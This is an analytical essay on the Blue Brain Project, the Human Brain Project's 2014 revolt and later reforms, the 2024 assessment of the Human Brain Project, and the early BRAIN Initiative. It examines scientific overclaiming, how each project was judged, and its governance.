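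Other researchers have since tested the rule. In *Simulation-based inference for efficient identification of generative models in computational connectomics* (2023), the best fit to measured connections put a synapse at only about 30% of the places where an axon and a dendrite passed through the same cubic micrometre, whereas the strict rule would require 100%. *Generation of dense statistical connectomes from sparse morphological data* defends the rule at a coarser scale, for estimating average connectivity rather than individual contacts. Evidence from the mapped mouse cortex is mixed. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* reports that some inhibitory neurons connect very selectively, while others seem to form synapses with whatever suitable cells are in reach.

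Not all the evidence against the simple rule applies to Blue Brain, because the team had modified the rule. In 2015, Kasthuri and colleagues reported that closeness predicted connections poorly in a fully mapped piece of mouse cortex. Markram and colleagues ran the same analysis on their model and got comparable results. The selective inhibitory neurons are a more serious problem because, apart from a few built-in exceptions, the 2015 algorithm could not represent a cell's preference for one type of partner over another within reach. Yet Markram had told the TED audience that neurons "choose very carefully who they connect with".

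### What the team predicted and tested

Markram and colleagues list 18 kinds of prediction, including the number of synapses between each pair of cell types and the effect of calcium on the network's activity. They also compared the model with experimental results they had not used to build it.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Total synapses in the tissue | 184 million in the model, 182 million estimated from electron microscopy |
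| Strength of ten types of connection | Correlation of 0.6 with measurements |
| Number of cells with certain chemical markers, by depth | Correlation of 0.65 |
| Lower calcium around the neurons | Slow, synchronized bursts stopped in the model, and then in new experiments on real slices |
| Response to moving one whisker | Similar timing, but too few neurons reduced their firing |
| Neurons that fire in step with the rest of the network | Present, but somewhat too common |

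The calcium result is the most persuasive, because the team made the prediction before doing the experiment. The near-perfect match in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the total would have been about the same with very different internal wiring. Only 20% of the 184 million synapses connect neurons inside the model. The team got the rest by assuming a standard density of synapses along the dendrites and filling the remaining space with connections from elsewhere in the brain.

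According to the paper's summary, simulations reproduced experiments "without parameter tuning". The team did leave the finished model's parameters unchanged when it recreated experiments on living animals. Earlier, however, the simulated synapses had been too weak, so the researchers had raised the published values about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones. They did this because of a measurement error that other groups had also noticed.

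They also chose to run the simulations near the calcium level at which the network switches between synchronized and irregular activity, usually 1.25 millimolar. In the studies they cite, the normal level in a living brain is 0.9 to 1.1, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. When they lowered the simulated level to 1.0, one of the reproduced effects, a precisely timed pattern of three spikes, disappeared. Some of the original experiments used anaesthetized animals, so the higher level may be defensible, but it did affect the result.

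EPFL's press release, *A major proof of concept for brain simulation* (2015), was more restrained than Markram had been on stage, calling the model a "first draft" and a first step. But its title fits poorly with his earlier talk, in which he had described the proof of concept as already done. The list of 18 predictions also omits the electrical "objects" that he had told the TED audience held all the information about a stimulus.

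Neuroscientists disagreed about what the paper had achieved. In a Science report quoted by Genetic Literacy Project, Zachary Mainen saw nothing striking in it "except that it was a lot of work". In Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*, the theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith objected that the model was far more complex than the phenomena it captured. Eliasmith had a stake in the question because he had built a rival model from much simpler neurons, but the paper itself offers some support for his objection. It showed that inhibition can cancel out correlated excitation, an effect that simpler theoretical models had already shown.

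Markram and colleagues saw the main value in combining scattered measurements and finding the ones that contradicted each other. Published counts of neurons in this kind of tissue ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the known number of synapses. The team counted again and found about 109,000. The new count was useful to experimenters whether or not anyone ever simulates a whole brain.

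### The larger cortex model

The project's later model of rat cortex is about 140 times larger. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes its 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, which span eight regions that process touch. The researchers recreated five published experiments but used two to calibrate the model, so three are independent tests. They also report where the model's activity differs from that of real brains.

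Isbister and colleagues also addressed the problem of selective inhibitory neurons. They built a second version of the wiring with targeting rules from the mouse connectome and compared its activity with the original's. Inhibitory neurons received more inhibition in the new version and needed more input from outside to fire at realistic rates. Responses to stimuli grew stronger in the upper layers and weaker in the deeper ones. The second version works much like a control model, and these differences show that Seung was right to worry about the wiring.

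The paper appeared in eLife, which publishes reviews and a short assessment alongside its articles. The assessment rates the findings "valuable", meaning that they matter to a subfield, and the evidence "solid", meaning that it broadly supports the claims, with minor weaknesses. These are respectable ratings, but a model of rat cortex is far from the human brain Markram promised in 2009.

### Seung's argument about success

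Seung made a broader objection in his 2012 book *Connectome*, which Scientific American excerpted. He thought Markram's attack on IBM had cast doubt on Blue Brain too. Seung argued that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim the result is like a brain. Adding more equations, or more detailed ones, does not prove the claim, so an independent test is needed. A finished simulation could be tested by asking people to tell it from the original, but no model was close enough for that, and researchers needed another way to know whether they were getting closer. According to Seung, Blue Brain had no well-defined criterion for this, so nobody could tell whether it was making progress.

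Seung also favoured an alternative, which was to map connectomes, but his argument does not depend on that preference. Its first steps are hard to dispute, and IBM's simulation had already shown that the number of equations in a simulation reveals little about it.

Seung's claim that there was no criterion is too strong for the later project, at least for small pieces of tissue, because the model's predictions could be checked against experiments. This objection was weak in 2012, when the project had published only parts of its work, but became much stronger in 2015. If the bursts had continued in real slices at low calcium, the model would have been wrong about something important.

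Part of his objection still holds. The team chose which experiments to recreate, partly based on what was technically feasible, and did not say in advance how close a match had to be. Markram and colleagues also point out that a mismatch could mean an error in the experimental data. They were probably right about the neuron counts, but a model becomes hard to refute if its makers can always blame the data. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the experiments and set the required accuracy beforehand, then run a simpler model on the same tasks to see whether the extra detail helps.

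Passing the tests would have shown only that a model resembled a piece of rat cortex. None of the tests measured progress towards a human brain, with its memory, language and behaviour. In 2015 Markram told Scientific American that simulating a human brain would need a billion times as many calculations as the rat model.

### The end of the project

The project closed at the end of 2024. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines the accomplished mission as overcoming most of the major obstacles to semi-automated reconstruction of mouse brains, and of parts of rat and human brains. In the TED talk, the mission had been to build a model of the human brain. The statement is otherwise careful, explaining that the models represent averages, not particular brains, and that some areas of the mouse brain have only simplified models.

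EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024) reports nearly 300 publications from the project. The team also released its software, data and many of its models through an open platform. Outsiders can now examine far more of the models than they could in 2009. The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit launched in 2025, continues the work.

The ten-year promise was unusually easy to test, since anyone could see in 2019 that no hologram had appeared at TED. But no funder, journal or scientific committee seems to have formally recorded the failure, and the Swiss government funded the project for another five years. The Atlantic did revisit the promise in July 2019, in an article that Ethical Psychology partly reposted. In it, the neuroscientist Anne Churchland said she could study her own questions with hundreds of thousands of simulated neurons, and that it was not clear to her what 70 billion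 would add.

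## The Human Brain Project and the revolt of 2014

The Human Brain Project was a European research programme that ran from October 2013 to September 2023. Henry Markram conceived it and at first led it from EPFL, where he was already running Blue Brain. Less than four years before the project won its funding, he had promised a brain within ten years. In January 2013 the European Commission chose the project as one of two winners in a competition for funding of about €1 billion each. In July 2014 neuroscientists from across Europe threatened to boycott it, and by the following March Markram had lost his place in its executive leadership.

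### The flagship competition

The European Commission started planning the competition in 2009. According to Scientific American, officials feared that Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing and digital services. They wanted a few very large research projects, called flagships, to help European industry take the lead in new technologies. The Commission invited proposals in July 2010 and paid six finalists to work out their plans. A jury of 25 experts then chose the Human Brain Project and a project to develop commercial uses for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

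*Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) names three of the selection criteria: scientific vision, impact on society and the size of the scientific community involved. All three favoured large promises. A plan to simulate the human brain, treat its diseases and design new kinds of computer could score well before anyone had shown that it would work, while a plan to map the wiring of one small brain region would have scored badly even if its methods were sound.

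The Commission did not publish the jurors' names, even after the decision. It told Scientific American that secrecy protected them from personal and professional repercussions. EPFL's *HBP Summit Showcases Successes of Year One* calls the jurors world-renowned, which outsiders could not confirm without the names. At least one was a neuroscientist, but the rest came from other fields, so few could have judged from their own research whether the simulation was feasible.

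Christoph Ebell, the project's executive director from 2015, told Scientific American that the promises grew through a "feedback loop". Someone in a meeting asks for more exciting wording, the next draft promises more, and soon everyone is repeating it, including the scientists. By his account, the overclaim could grow without anyone lying. He thought the amount of money at stake made the loop very effective.

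Ebell may not have witnessed the earlier meetings, since BioCentury's *Management tracks* (2018) dates his first post in the project to 2013, the year of the award. He was also in charge of reforming the project when he gave the interview, and could blame its problems on the system he had inherited. Still, his account carries some weight because executives rarely volunteer that their own project won its funding with inflated promises.

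Even the €1 billion figure was an exaggeration if read as a grant from the Commission. Frégnac and Laurent explain in a supplement to their article that the Commission expected to pay about half, at roughly €50 million a year, depending on its budget and the project's performance. Other funders would have to supply the rest. The Commission provided €54 million for the first 30 months, about a twentieth of the advertised sum.

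### An infrastructure or a simulated brain

The project's formal aim was much less dramatic than its public image. In slides for its national funders, the Human Brain Project (2015) describes the goal as a "world-leading federated ICT infrastructure for Brain Research", meaning a network of computers, databases and software that scientists everywhere could use. The infrastructure had six parts, called platforms, which covered brain data and atlases, simulation, supercomputing, patient records, brain-inspired hardware, and virtual robots for testing brain models.

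The next slide also promises a "working simulation of the brain". EPFL goes further and says the project's "ultimate goal" is a simulation on the scale of the human brain.

One project can pursue both aims, but each would need a different check. An infrastructure succeeds if researchers use it and get better results, and users can report whether they do. By September 2015, more than 600 people had signed up for the project's online workspace, though all belonged to the project. The slides do not specify what a "working simulation" must do, so Seung's objection that Blue Brain lacked a criterion for success applies here too.

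### The open letter

In spring 2014 the project's three-person executive committee, led by Markram, set off the revolt by proposing to remove the cognitive neuroscience subproject from the core programme in the second phase. The subproject, which studied how brains produce perception, memory and decisions, had been part of the first phase. Its 18 principal investigators, including its director, resigned. The committee also dropped research on monkeys and other non-human primates, and limited experiments mainly to human brain imaging and atlases.

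On 7 July a group of neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva coordinated it. The signatories objected to the project's narrow approach and the quality of its governance. They called on the Commission to have the project reviewed openly by independent scientists with a range of views. If the review could not meet those conditions, they wanted the Commission and member states to move the money to general neuroscience, preferably through grants to individual researchers. If the Commission did neither, the signatories would not apply for the project's "partnering projects" and would urge their colleagues not to apply either.

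About 150 scientists signed at first. Science Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reported more than 500 signatures three days later, and the total eventually passed 800. The first signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October for their work on how the brain represents space.

The number of signatures shows how widespread the discontent was, but many signatories also had something to gain, since they could apply for the kind of individual grants they recommended. Their main charge was that the project lacked a realistic plan for understanding brain function, "contrary to how it was sold", as Mainen says in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*. Whatever the signatories' motives, anyone could check this charge by comparing the project's advertised goals with a plan that removed the study of cognition.

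The threat of a boycott was serious because the project relied on outside scientists to raise much of its money. The Commission would provide half the funding, for a core team, and scientists elsewhere in Europe would apply to national and regional agencies for most of the rest. The project's managers would then decide which of those scientists could join as partners. Frégnac and Laurent warned that without these scientists the planned databases might stay empty. The signatories were therefore threatening to withhold both money and data, and they would lose little by doing so, since they could still apply for ordinary grants.

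It is hard to tell how much the boycott itself achieved. By September 2015 the project had six partners, so some scientists did take part. But few member states had committed any of their expected contribution of about $570 million, according to Scientific American. They may have been responding to the boycott or had other uses for the money.

### The argument in *Nature* and the project's defence

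On 4 September 2014, *Nature* published an article by Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent that gave the critics' scientific case in more detail. Frégnac led a neuroscience unit at CNRS, the French national research organisation. Laurent, who had signed the letter, directed the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt.

Frégnac and Laurent argued that a large simulation is of little use unless data constrain it and researchers use it to test a precise hypothesis. The project had neither a detailed connectome to guide its model nor a biological hypothesis for the model to test. It planned to collect mostly existing data and feed them into simulations, without experiments to correct the simulations when they went wrong. Frégnac and Laurent called this "at best, a waste of time and money", and thought the revised project looked like an expensive extension of Blue Brain.

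Supporters compared the project with two earlier successes, the Human Genome Project, which had also faced early opposition, and CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Richard Frackowiak, one of the Human Brain Project's three executive directors, called it "a CERN for the brain". Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had well-defined goals and mainly technological obstacles, and that physicists had built CERN around shared instruments for testing hypotheses. These distinctions are fair. Genome researchers knew what a finished sequence would consist of, but nobody had defined a finished brain simulation.

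In the article, Frégnac and Laurent also admit that they and many other neuroscientists had joined the project despite disagreeing with some of the promises used to sell it. They had hoped collaboration would improve the details, and an opportunity of that size seemed unlikely to come again. Some of the people best able to challenge the claim in 2012 had decided to tolerate it.

The project's leaders had answered the open letter on 9 July. The NESS (2014) quotes the opening of their reply, in which they say that the letter "saddened" them and invite the signatories to a direct scientific exchange. They said that cognition was still vital, but that the core programme had to build the platforms first. They added that cognitive neuroscience could continue in partnering projects and would later become the largest neuroscience component.

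It is risky to build tools without the people who are supposed to use them, even if building the tools first sounds reasonable. The project later took much the same view, writing in its 2015 slides that the needs of research must drive the infrastructure, "or else there will be no users". The move would also have changed more than the schedule, because it would have left cognitive neuroscientists to find their own funding.

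The leaders conceded that they shared the uncertainty about large-scale simulation. They called the simulated brain "a vision, a target" and expected the benefits to come from the technology developed along the way. That is a defensible reason to build the technology, but a much weaker claim than the one the public had heard, because the project could then count as a success without ever simulating a brain.

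### When the mediation began

Accounts differ on who started the mediation and when. According to Scientific American, Markram started it in March 2015. Research Professional News reports that the Commission requested it, while the Human Brain Project's slides attribute it to a decision by its board of directors in October 2014. The slides are not entirely reliable, since they date both the mediation report and the Commission's review to March 2014, before the open letter.

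Other evidence supports autumn 2014 as the start of the mediation. Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2014) reported on 17 September that a mediator had just been appointed, and Seed Daily's *Human Brain Project has a Change of Heart* (2015) also dates the board's decision to October. The Commission may have pressed for mediation before the board formally agreed to it. The mediation ended in March 2015.

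The board voted to disband the executive committee on 26 February 2015, as Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015) reports, before either report was public. The directors may already have known what the mediators would recommend. Science Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015) mistakenly places the committee's removal after the mediation report, which it dates to May.

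| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July 2014 | Neuroscientists publish the open letter |
| September–October 2014 | A mediator takes up the case, and the board launches the mediation |
| 26 February 2015 | The board votes to disband the executive committee |
| 3 March 2015 | The Commission issues its own review |
| 9 March 2015 | The mediators release their recommendations |
| 18 March 2015 | The board adopts the recommendations |
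| 19 March 2015 | The full mediation report appears |
| 30 October 2015 | The Commission signs an agreement to continue funding |

### What the mediators found

Wolfgang Marquardt, director of the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, chaired the mediation. Scientific American reports that the committee had 27 scientists, while Seed Daily describes two working groups with 30 experts from inside and outside the project. All but two of the 27 agreed with the critics on almost every point. Scientific American does not name the two or give their reasons.

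The committee included members with interests on both sides of the dispute. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, had signed the open letter. Marquardt's institute ran one of the project's supercomputers and had good reason to want the project to survive. Because both sides were represented, the committee's near-unanimous verdict is stronger evidence than several hundred signatures from one side.

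The 53-page report's strongest criticism is of conflicts of interest. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, which distributed money among 112 institutions. Markram and several other board members also ran projects that received some of it. He belonged to all the advisory boards while also reporting to them, and according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, he appointed members of the management team. An adviser who thought the simulation was premature would thus have had to tell a board that included Markram, and then rely on a leadership he dominated to act on the advice.

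Establishing these facts required access to the project's rules and membership lists, but no theory of the brain. The scientific findings depended more on judgement, because the mediators had no finished model to test and had to assess what the field could achieve in ten years. According to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015), they called the project "visionary" but "overly ambitious" about both whole-brain simulation and benefits for health. They also criticised it for raising "unrealistic expectations" and losing scientific credibility as a result.

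To address both problems, they recommended creating a new, independent organisation to manage the project and returning cognitive and systems neuroscience to the core programme, along with experiments on primates. (Systems neuroscience studies how groups of neurons work together.) They supported the data and computing platforms but asked the project to develop and test them with neuroscientists and doctors.

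Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that they recommended dividing the simulation work into smaller, better-defined computing problems. This was the most direct remedy for the overclaim, because a team that promises to simulate the human brain can always say it needs more time. If it promises instead to model one aspect of visual processing, a failure can be clear to everyone within a few years.

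The mediators also warned that the project was running short of money. EU funding was shrinking, national agencies were reluctant to become partners, and the scientific goals were widening. The mediators' recommendation to bring back cognitive neuroscience would widen the goals further, and the project would have to pay for more research from a smaller budget.

### The Commission's own review

Horizon 2020 Projects' *Commission introduces changes to HBP* describes the Commission's review of the project's first year, a three-day examination in Brussels by 19 independent experts. They thought the project's tools would speed up neuroscience but criticized its management. Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* quotes their advice to make decisions "simple, fair, and transparent" and to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations". The experts gave the project until June to improve.

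Both sides thought the review vindicated them. Pouget told ScienceInsider that the reviewers were making exactly the critics' points. Philippe Gillet, who had become president of the project's board in September 2014, did not consider the assessment entirely negative, and the project called it a "positive review" in its slides. Both readings are fair, since the reviewers praised much of the work and also demanded changes to how the project was run.

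Both reports warned about expectations, but the mediators were far more specific about governance, showing who held which positions and how money reached the people who allocated it. According to *Human Brain Project review panel recommends reforms* (Yirka, 2015), the Commission's experts asked for fairer decisions but left it to the mediators to say how to achieve them. Going further would have been uncomfortable for the Commission, because it had chosen the project and approved its management.

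The reviewers also stayed anonymous to the public, though the project knew who they were. Anonymity in ordinary peer review protects reviewers from the people they judge, but here it kept their names from the scientists who had asked for a transparent review.

### What changed and what did not

Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2015), citing the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps*, reports that the board's vote on 18 March restored cognitive neuroscience to the centre of the project. The board also set up a group to redesign the project's governance, with current and former heads of international scientific organisations. In May the project opened a competition for new work in cognitive and systems neuroscience, and chose four projects in September.

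Markram lost his executive role but remained eligible for funding. By autumn 2015 his own management had ordered him not to speak to the press, and Ebell said Markram had stopped attending internal meetings. Ebell (2016) later told national funders that the project had faced "existential" challenges in 2014 and early 2015.

| Complaint | Change by the end of 2015 | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Three directors held most of the power | A 22-member board took over | EPFL was still the coordinating institution in 2018 |
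| No cognitive neuroscience in the core programme | Four new projects, chosen by open competition | They received about a tenth of the core budget |
| Insiders allocated money to themselves | Ebell promised that every group would have to reapply every two years | Half of the €1 billion still depended on other funders |
| An unrealistic promise to simulate the brain | A focus on memory, the sleep–wake cycle, vision and consciousness | A "working simulation of the brain" was still among the stated aims |
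| Secret selection and review | No reported change | The Commission continued to defend the secrecy |

The focus on four functions only partly followed the mediators' advice. Scientists can compare models of memory and the sleep–wake cycle with many measurements, but they do not agree on how to measure consciousness, which makes it a strange choice for a project trying to lower expectations.

On 30 October 2015 the Commission formally agreed to keep funding the project. Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding* puts the Commission's contribution at €89 million a year, but the project's slides give €89 million for the two years from April 2016. The slides are probably right, because €89 million a year would be almost twice what the Commission had planned.

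Some of the leading neuroscientists from the first phase decided to stay out of the next one and see how the project developed. Frégnac was "still sceptical", but Katrin Amunts, a neuroanatomist at Jülich who helped lead the work on human brain data, thought the reformed project had a tighter focus and a better chance of success. Disputes about management continued, and Ebell resigned in August 2018. In a joint statement, he and EPFL cited differences of opinion on governance and strategy.

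### The claim or the governance

The scientific claim was arguably the underlying cause of the dispute. Even a fair board could not have supplied the missing connectome or explained what a simulated brain was supposed to do. If Markram had proposed only shared data and computing tools, he would have faced much less opposition, since Dayan and Mainen both supported that part of the work, but he might also have lost the competition.

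The case against the governance is stronger, because ambitious scientists asking for €1 billion will often promise too much, and a funder can plan for that. Neuroscientists had publicly doubted Markram's promise before the Commission made its choice, but no person or committee had both the knowledge to recognise the overclaim and the power to act on it. Andreas Herz, a computational neuroscientist who served on the mediation committee, told Scientific American that the EU's decision-making was a bigger problem than the project itself.

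The graphene flagship was chosen in the same competition, by the same secret jury, and faced no comparable revolt. Its subproject leaders had seats on the executive board, which suggests that better management helped. But it also had a known material and a clear engineering goal, so the comparison can't show whether good governance or a more modest claim made the difference.

The promise to simulate the brain was no less realistic when critics objected in July 2014 than it had been in 2012, when many neuroscientists signed up. Some of those neuroscientists had since lost their place in the core programme. Adding neuroscientists to the jury would therefore not have been enough if they had expected to share in the funding, and Frégnac and Laurent report that the proposal initially included more than 240 laboratories. The Commission would have needed experts from outside the consortium and a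 definition of success for them to apply. The mediators took about five months to conclude that the goal was too ambitious, whereas the Commission had two and a half years between its call for proposals and its decision.

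## How the brain megaprojects were judged later

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. Ten months later, a panel appointed by the European Commission judged it a success, but against a different goal. The large programme that the United States started in 2013, the BRAIN Initiative, promised research tools instead of a simulated brain. That promise is easier to keep, but it also makes the programme hard to check, because almost any outcome would count as success.

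### The Human Brain Project from 2016 to 2023

*Nature* looked back on the project in an August 2023 article, which Scientific American reprinted as *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The project launched its six platforms in 2016, and Katrin Amunts, its scientific director from that year, conceded that they were "rather independent" at first. The top management changed several times before 2020. In its last three years, the project worked on combining the platforms' technologies into EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data, atlases, models and software with access to supercomputers.

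One of the main results was an atlas of the human brain with maps of about 200 regions. Researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and scanned the slices. Because they used several people's brains, the maps show how likely each region is to lie at a given place.

Another was The Virtual Brain, a program that models the whole brain without individual neurons. It divides the brain into regions and describes the combined activity of each region's neurons with a few equations. To model a patient with epilepsy, researchers take the connections between regions from the patient's brain scans and give each region equations that can produce a seizure. They then adjust the model until it matches recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain. The adjusted model indicates where the seizures start, and so which tissue a surgeon would want to remove.

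In 2019 the researchers began a trial with 356 patients at French hospitals to find out whether such models make surgery more successful. This is a much better test than asking whether a simulation looks lifelike, because whether the patients' seizures stop doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model.

### The assessment of 2024

The Commission's panel finished its report in July 2024. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's specific objective as building a computing infrastructure to help neuroscientists collect, share, analyse and model data. It concludes that the project achieved this by delivering EBRAINS.

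The panel had five members, four from universities and one from industry. The Commission published their names, which it had not done for the jury that chose the project or for the 2015 reviewers. The Commission called them external and independent, but all five had taken part in its regular reviews of the project. They therefore knew the work well, and were partly judging the results of their own earlier advice.

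Most of their evidence came from the project and the Commission. They read the project's final report, brochures and activity reports, and the Commission's earlier reviews. They also interviewed people within the consortium and name three of them, including Amunts. They list no interviews with critics or outside users of EBRAINS. They repeat the mistaken date that the project's slides give for the mediation report.

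The project exceeded its targets on nine of the 15 performance indicators it had set for itself, especially the number of institutions that used or contributed to EBRAINS. The panel does not give results for the other six, so the project may have met those targets exactly or missed them.

Usage is a sensible measure of an infrastructure, but the figures for EBRAINS are hard to interpret. By September 2023 it had 8,475 users from 1,491 institutions. The panel calls them "returning users" in its summary, but warns in a later chapter that the figures do not separate out people who logged in only once, and that there is no exact count of users outside the consortium. Since the project had only 155 partner institutions, about nine-tenths of the institutions must have been outside it. That is encouraging, although a single visitor may have been enough for an institution to be counted.

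The panel praised the atlas, the epilepsy research and the conversion of two brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, into services for outside researchers. It counted more than 3,000 publications and 12 start-up companies. Some of the praise goes further than the evidence. For example, Pipa and colleagues credited the project with "a truly personalised medical approach" before the epilepsy trial's results were reported.

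They were more critical in the chapters on individual fields. The early research on cognition had produced no major breakthroughs, doctors and researchers made little use of the platform for sharing patient data, and the work on AI was fragmented. The robotics researchers had only partly connected their work with the brain models. None of these criticisms appears in the concluding chapter.

They are also absent from the announcement by EBRAINS, which now runs the infrastructure. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes the panel's conclusion as "strongly positive" and quotes Amunts, by then its joint chief executive, who was glad that people "from the outside" had recognised the project's success. Like the university press releases that Sumner and colleagues studied, the announcement left out qualifications that were in the original.

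### The missing verdict on a simulated brain

Pipa and colleagues call brain simulation probably one of the project's most successful activities, but they never state whether anyone simulated a whole human brain at the level of cells, leaving readers to infer the answer from remarks in different chapters. The panel writes that enough information exists to build large models, but running them in cellular detail takes more computing power than most researchers can get. Supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of a large network at that level. Work to connect the smallest scales of the brain with behaviour is "still in its early phase", and the Virtual Brain models cannot yet represent cognition.

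The panel describes a demonstration of different states of consciousness as including "a full brain simulation", which could mislead a hurried reader. The researchers built the simulation in The Virtual Brain, so it covers the entire brain but without fine detail, and it differs from what Markram had promised.

Scientific American states that the project did not achieve its goal of simulating the whole human brain. The article credits the project with the atlas, the epilepsy models and EBRAINS, and quotes defenders and critics. Viktor Jirsa, a member of the project's board, thought researchers now had all the tools to build "a real digital brain twin". Yves Frégnac, a leading critic in 2014 and by then a member of the project, saw only "bits of the brain". Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who had left after signing the open letter, said the project had not produced the conceptual breakthrough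 he would expect from ten years of work.

The panel's report is stronger evidence of how well particular tools work, because the article relies on interviews. But anyone can see without confidential documents that no simulated human brain exists. The panel evidently knew the article, since its report quotes a remark by Amunts from it, yet the panel did not respond to the statement about the missed goal.

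### Whether the yardstick moved

Defenders of the assessment can correctly reply that infrastructure had been a stated goal since 2012. In the original grant proposal, which the panel quotes in its chapter on the project's history, the aims were to build an "integrated ICT infrastructure" for a worldwide research effort and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Both aims appear in the same sentence, but the panel's summary of the objective omits the second.

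| Goal | Who stated it | Deadline | Result by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared computing infrastructure | The project, in its grant proposal | The end of the project | Delivered as EBRAINS |
| Emulation of the brain's computational capabilities | The project, in the same sentence | None ("ultimately") | Not reached |
| A simulation of the human brain at the level of cells | Markram, in public | Within a decade | Not reached |

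The panel therefore picked a goal that was already in the proposal and that the project had reached. Its choice is defensible, because the infrastructure was the only part of the proposal that the project could reasonably have finished in ten years. The word "ultimately" sets no date for the emulation, and "computational capabilities" is so vague that people could argue for years about whether a machine had matched them. Markram's public promise was much clearer, and it had helped to make the project famous.

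Restating a goal is sometimes reasonable. In 2015 the mediators asked the project to define concrete objectives achievable in the time available. The project publicly narrowed its research eight years before it ended, so anyone who disliked the new goals could object before the results came in. A project needs to change course when its first plan proves unrealistic, but its evaluators should still record what happened to that plan. The panel could have done this in two sentences, by noting that the simulation had not happened and that the project had stopped concentrating on it.

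The omission matters to the next funding competition because applicants can promise too much without penalty if the final evaluation ignores their most ambitious goals. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the project, told Scientific American that it might not have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

The assessment also came too late to affect the most immediate funding decision. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, but it reopened the call in June. It then funded EBRAINS 2.0, which started in January 2024, half a year before the panel finished, and was to run until 2026.

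### Who paid the €607 million

Pipa and colleagues write that the project received €607 million in EU funding, but Scientific American reports that €607 million was the total from all sources and that €406 million of it came from the EU. If Scientific American is right, Pipa and colleagues overstated the EU's contribution by about half.

The lower figure, €406 million, is almost certainly right, judging by earlier payments. The Commission provided €54 million for the first 30 months and €89 million for the next two years, or €143 million up to March 2018. To reach €406 million over the project's remaining five and a half years, the EU would have had to pay about €48 million a year, close to the €50 million a year that it had planned from the start. To reach €607 million, it would have had to pay about €84 million a year, and there is no sign that it decided to do so. The panel probably mistook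 the project's total funding, €607 million, for the EU's share.

By the corrected figure, most of the shortfall from the advertised €1 billion came from the other funders, who contributed about €201 million, or two-fifths of their planned half. The Commission paid roughly four-fifths of its half.

### The American plan

President Barack Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) in April 2013, before scientists had worked out what it should do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, leads much of the work. Its director asked a group of 15 experts that April to set the initiative's goals. They included Terry Sejnowski, who had commented on IBM's cat-scale simulation.

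The group took 14 months to produce its final plan. *The BRAIN Initiative* (Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues, 2015), written by the group's members, describes four workshops in the summer of 2013, all open to public comment, followed by an interim report in September and further consultation with neuroscientists, doctors and patients' groups. NIH based its first calls for proposals on the interim report rather than waiting for the final plan. It awarded $46 million in the 2014 fiscal year, about 1% of what the group would recommend for the following decade.

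The final plan, NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014), has seven goals. They include identifying the brain's cell types, mapping its circuits, recording the activity of many more neurons at once, and developing ways to switch chosen cells on or off. The seventh is to combine all the new methods to explain how brain activity produces thought, emotion and action. The plan recommends raising annual spending to $400 million by 2020 and to $500 million from 2021 to 2025.

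Researchers compete for BRAIN Initiative grants. NIH publishes a call, other scientists score the applications for merit, and NIH chooses among the best-scoring ones according to its priorities. A laboratory that disagreed with the planners' favourite theory could still win a grant for a good microscope. In the Human Brain Project, by contrast, Markram and his fellow directors had controlled both the plan and much of the budget.

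The plan also made grand claims. It said the most important outcome "will be a comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function", and that the coming advances would change human society forever. There was no evidence to justify "will", so these statements are overclaims too. But the plan, unlike Markram, also made smaller promises that others could check. For instance, it projected a first draft of a census of cell types in the whole mouse brain, with genetic tools for reaching at least 200 of those types.

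### The review of 2019

Halfway through the programme, NIH appointed a second working group to compare the results with the 2014 goals. The group held public workshops and meetings, and NIH published a draft report for comment before its advisory committee endorsed the final version in October 2019. By then the initiative had spent nearly $1 billion on more than 550 projects.

The best results were in the census of cell types. According to NIH's *The Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Initiative 2.0* (2019), progress "far exceeded expectations". The planners of 2014 would have been content if, after five years, researchers had agreed on how to define a cell type in one or two well-known tissues and had extended the method to a few other areas. Then researchers gained a faster technique that measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of many individual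 cells. By 2019 they had used it on millions of cells from several parts of the mouse brain and could distinguish more than 100 groups of cells in the visual cortex alone.

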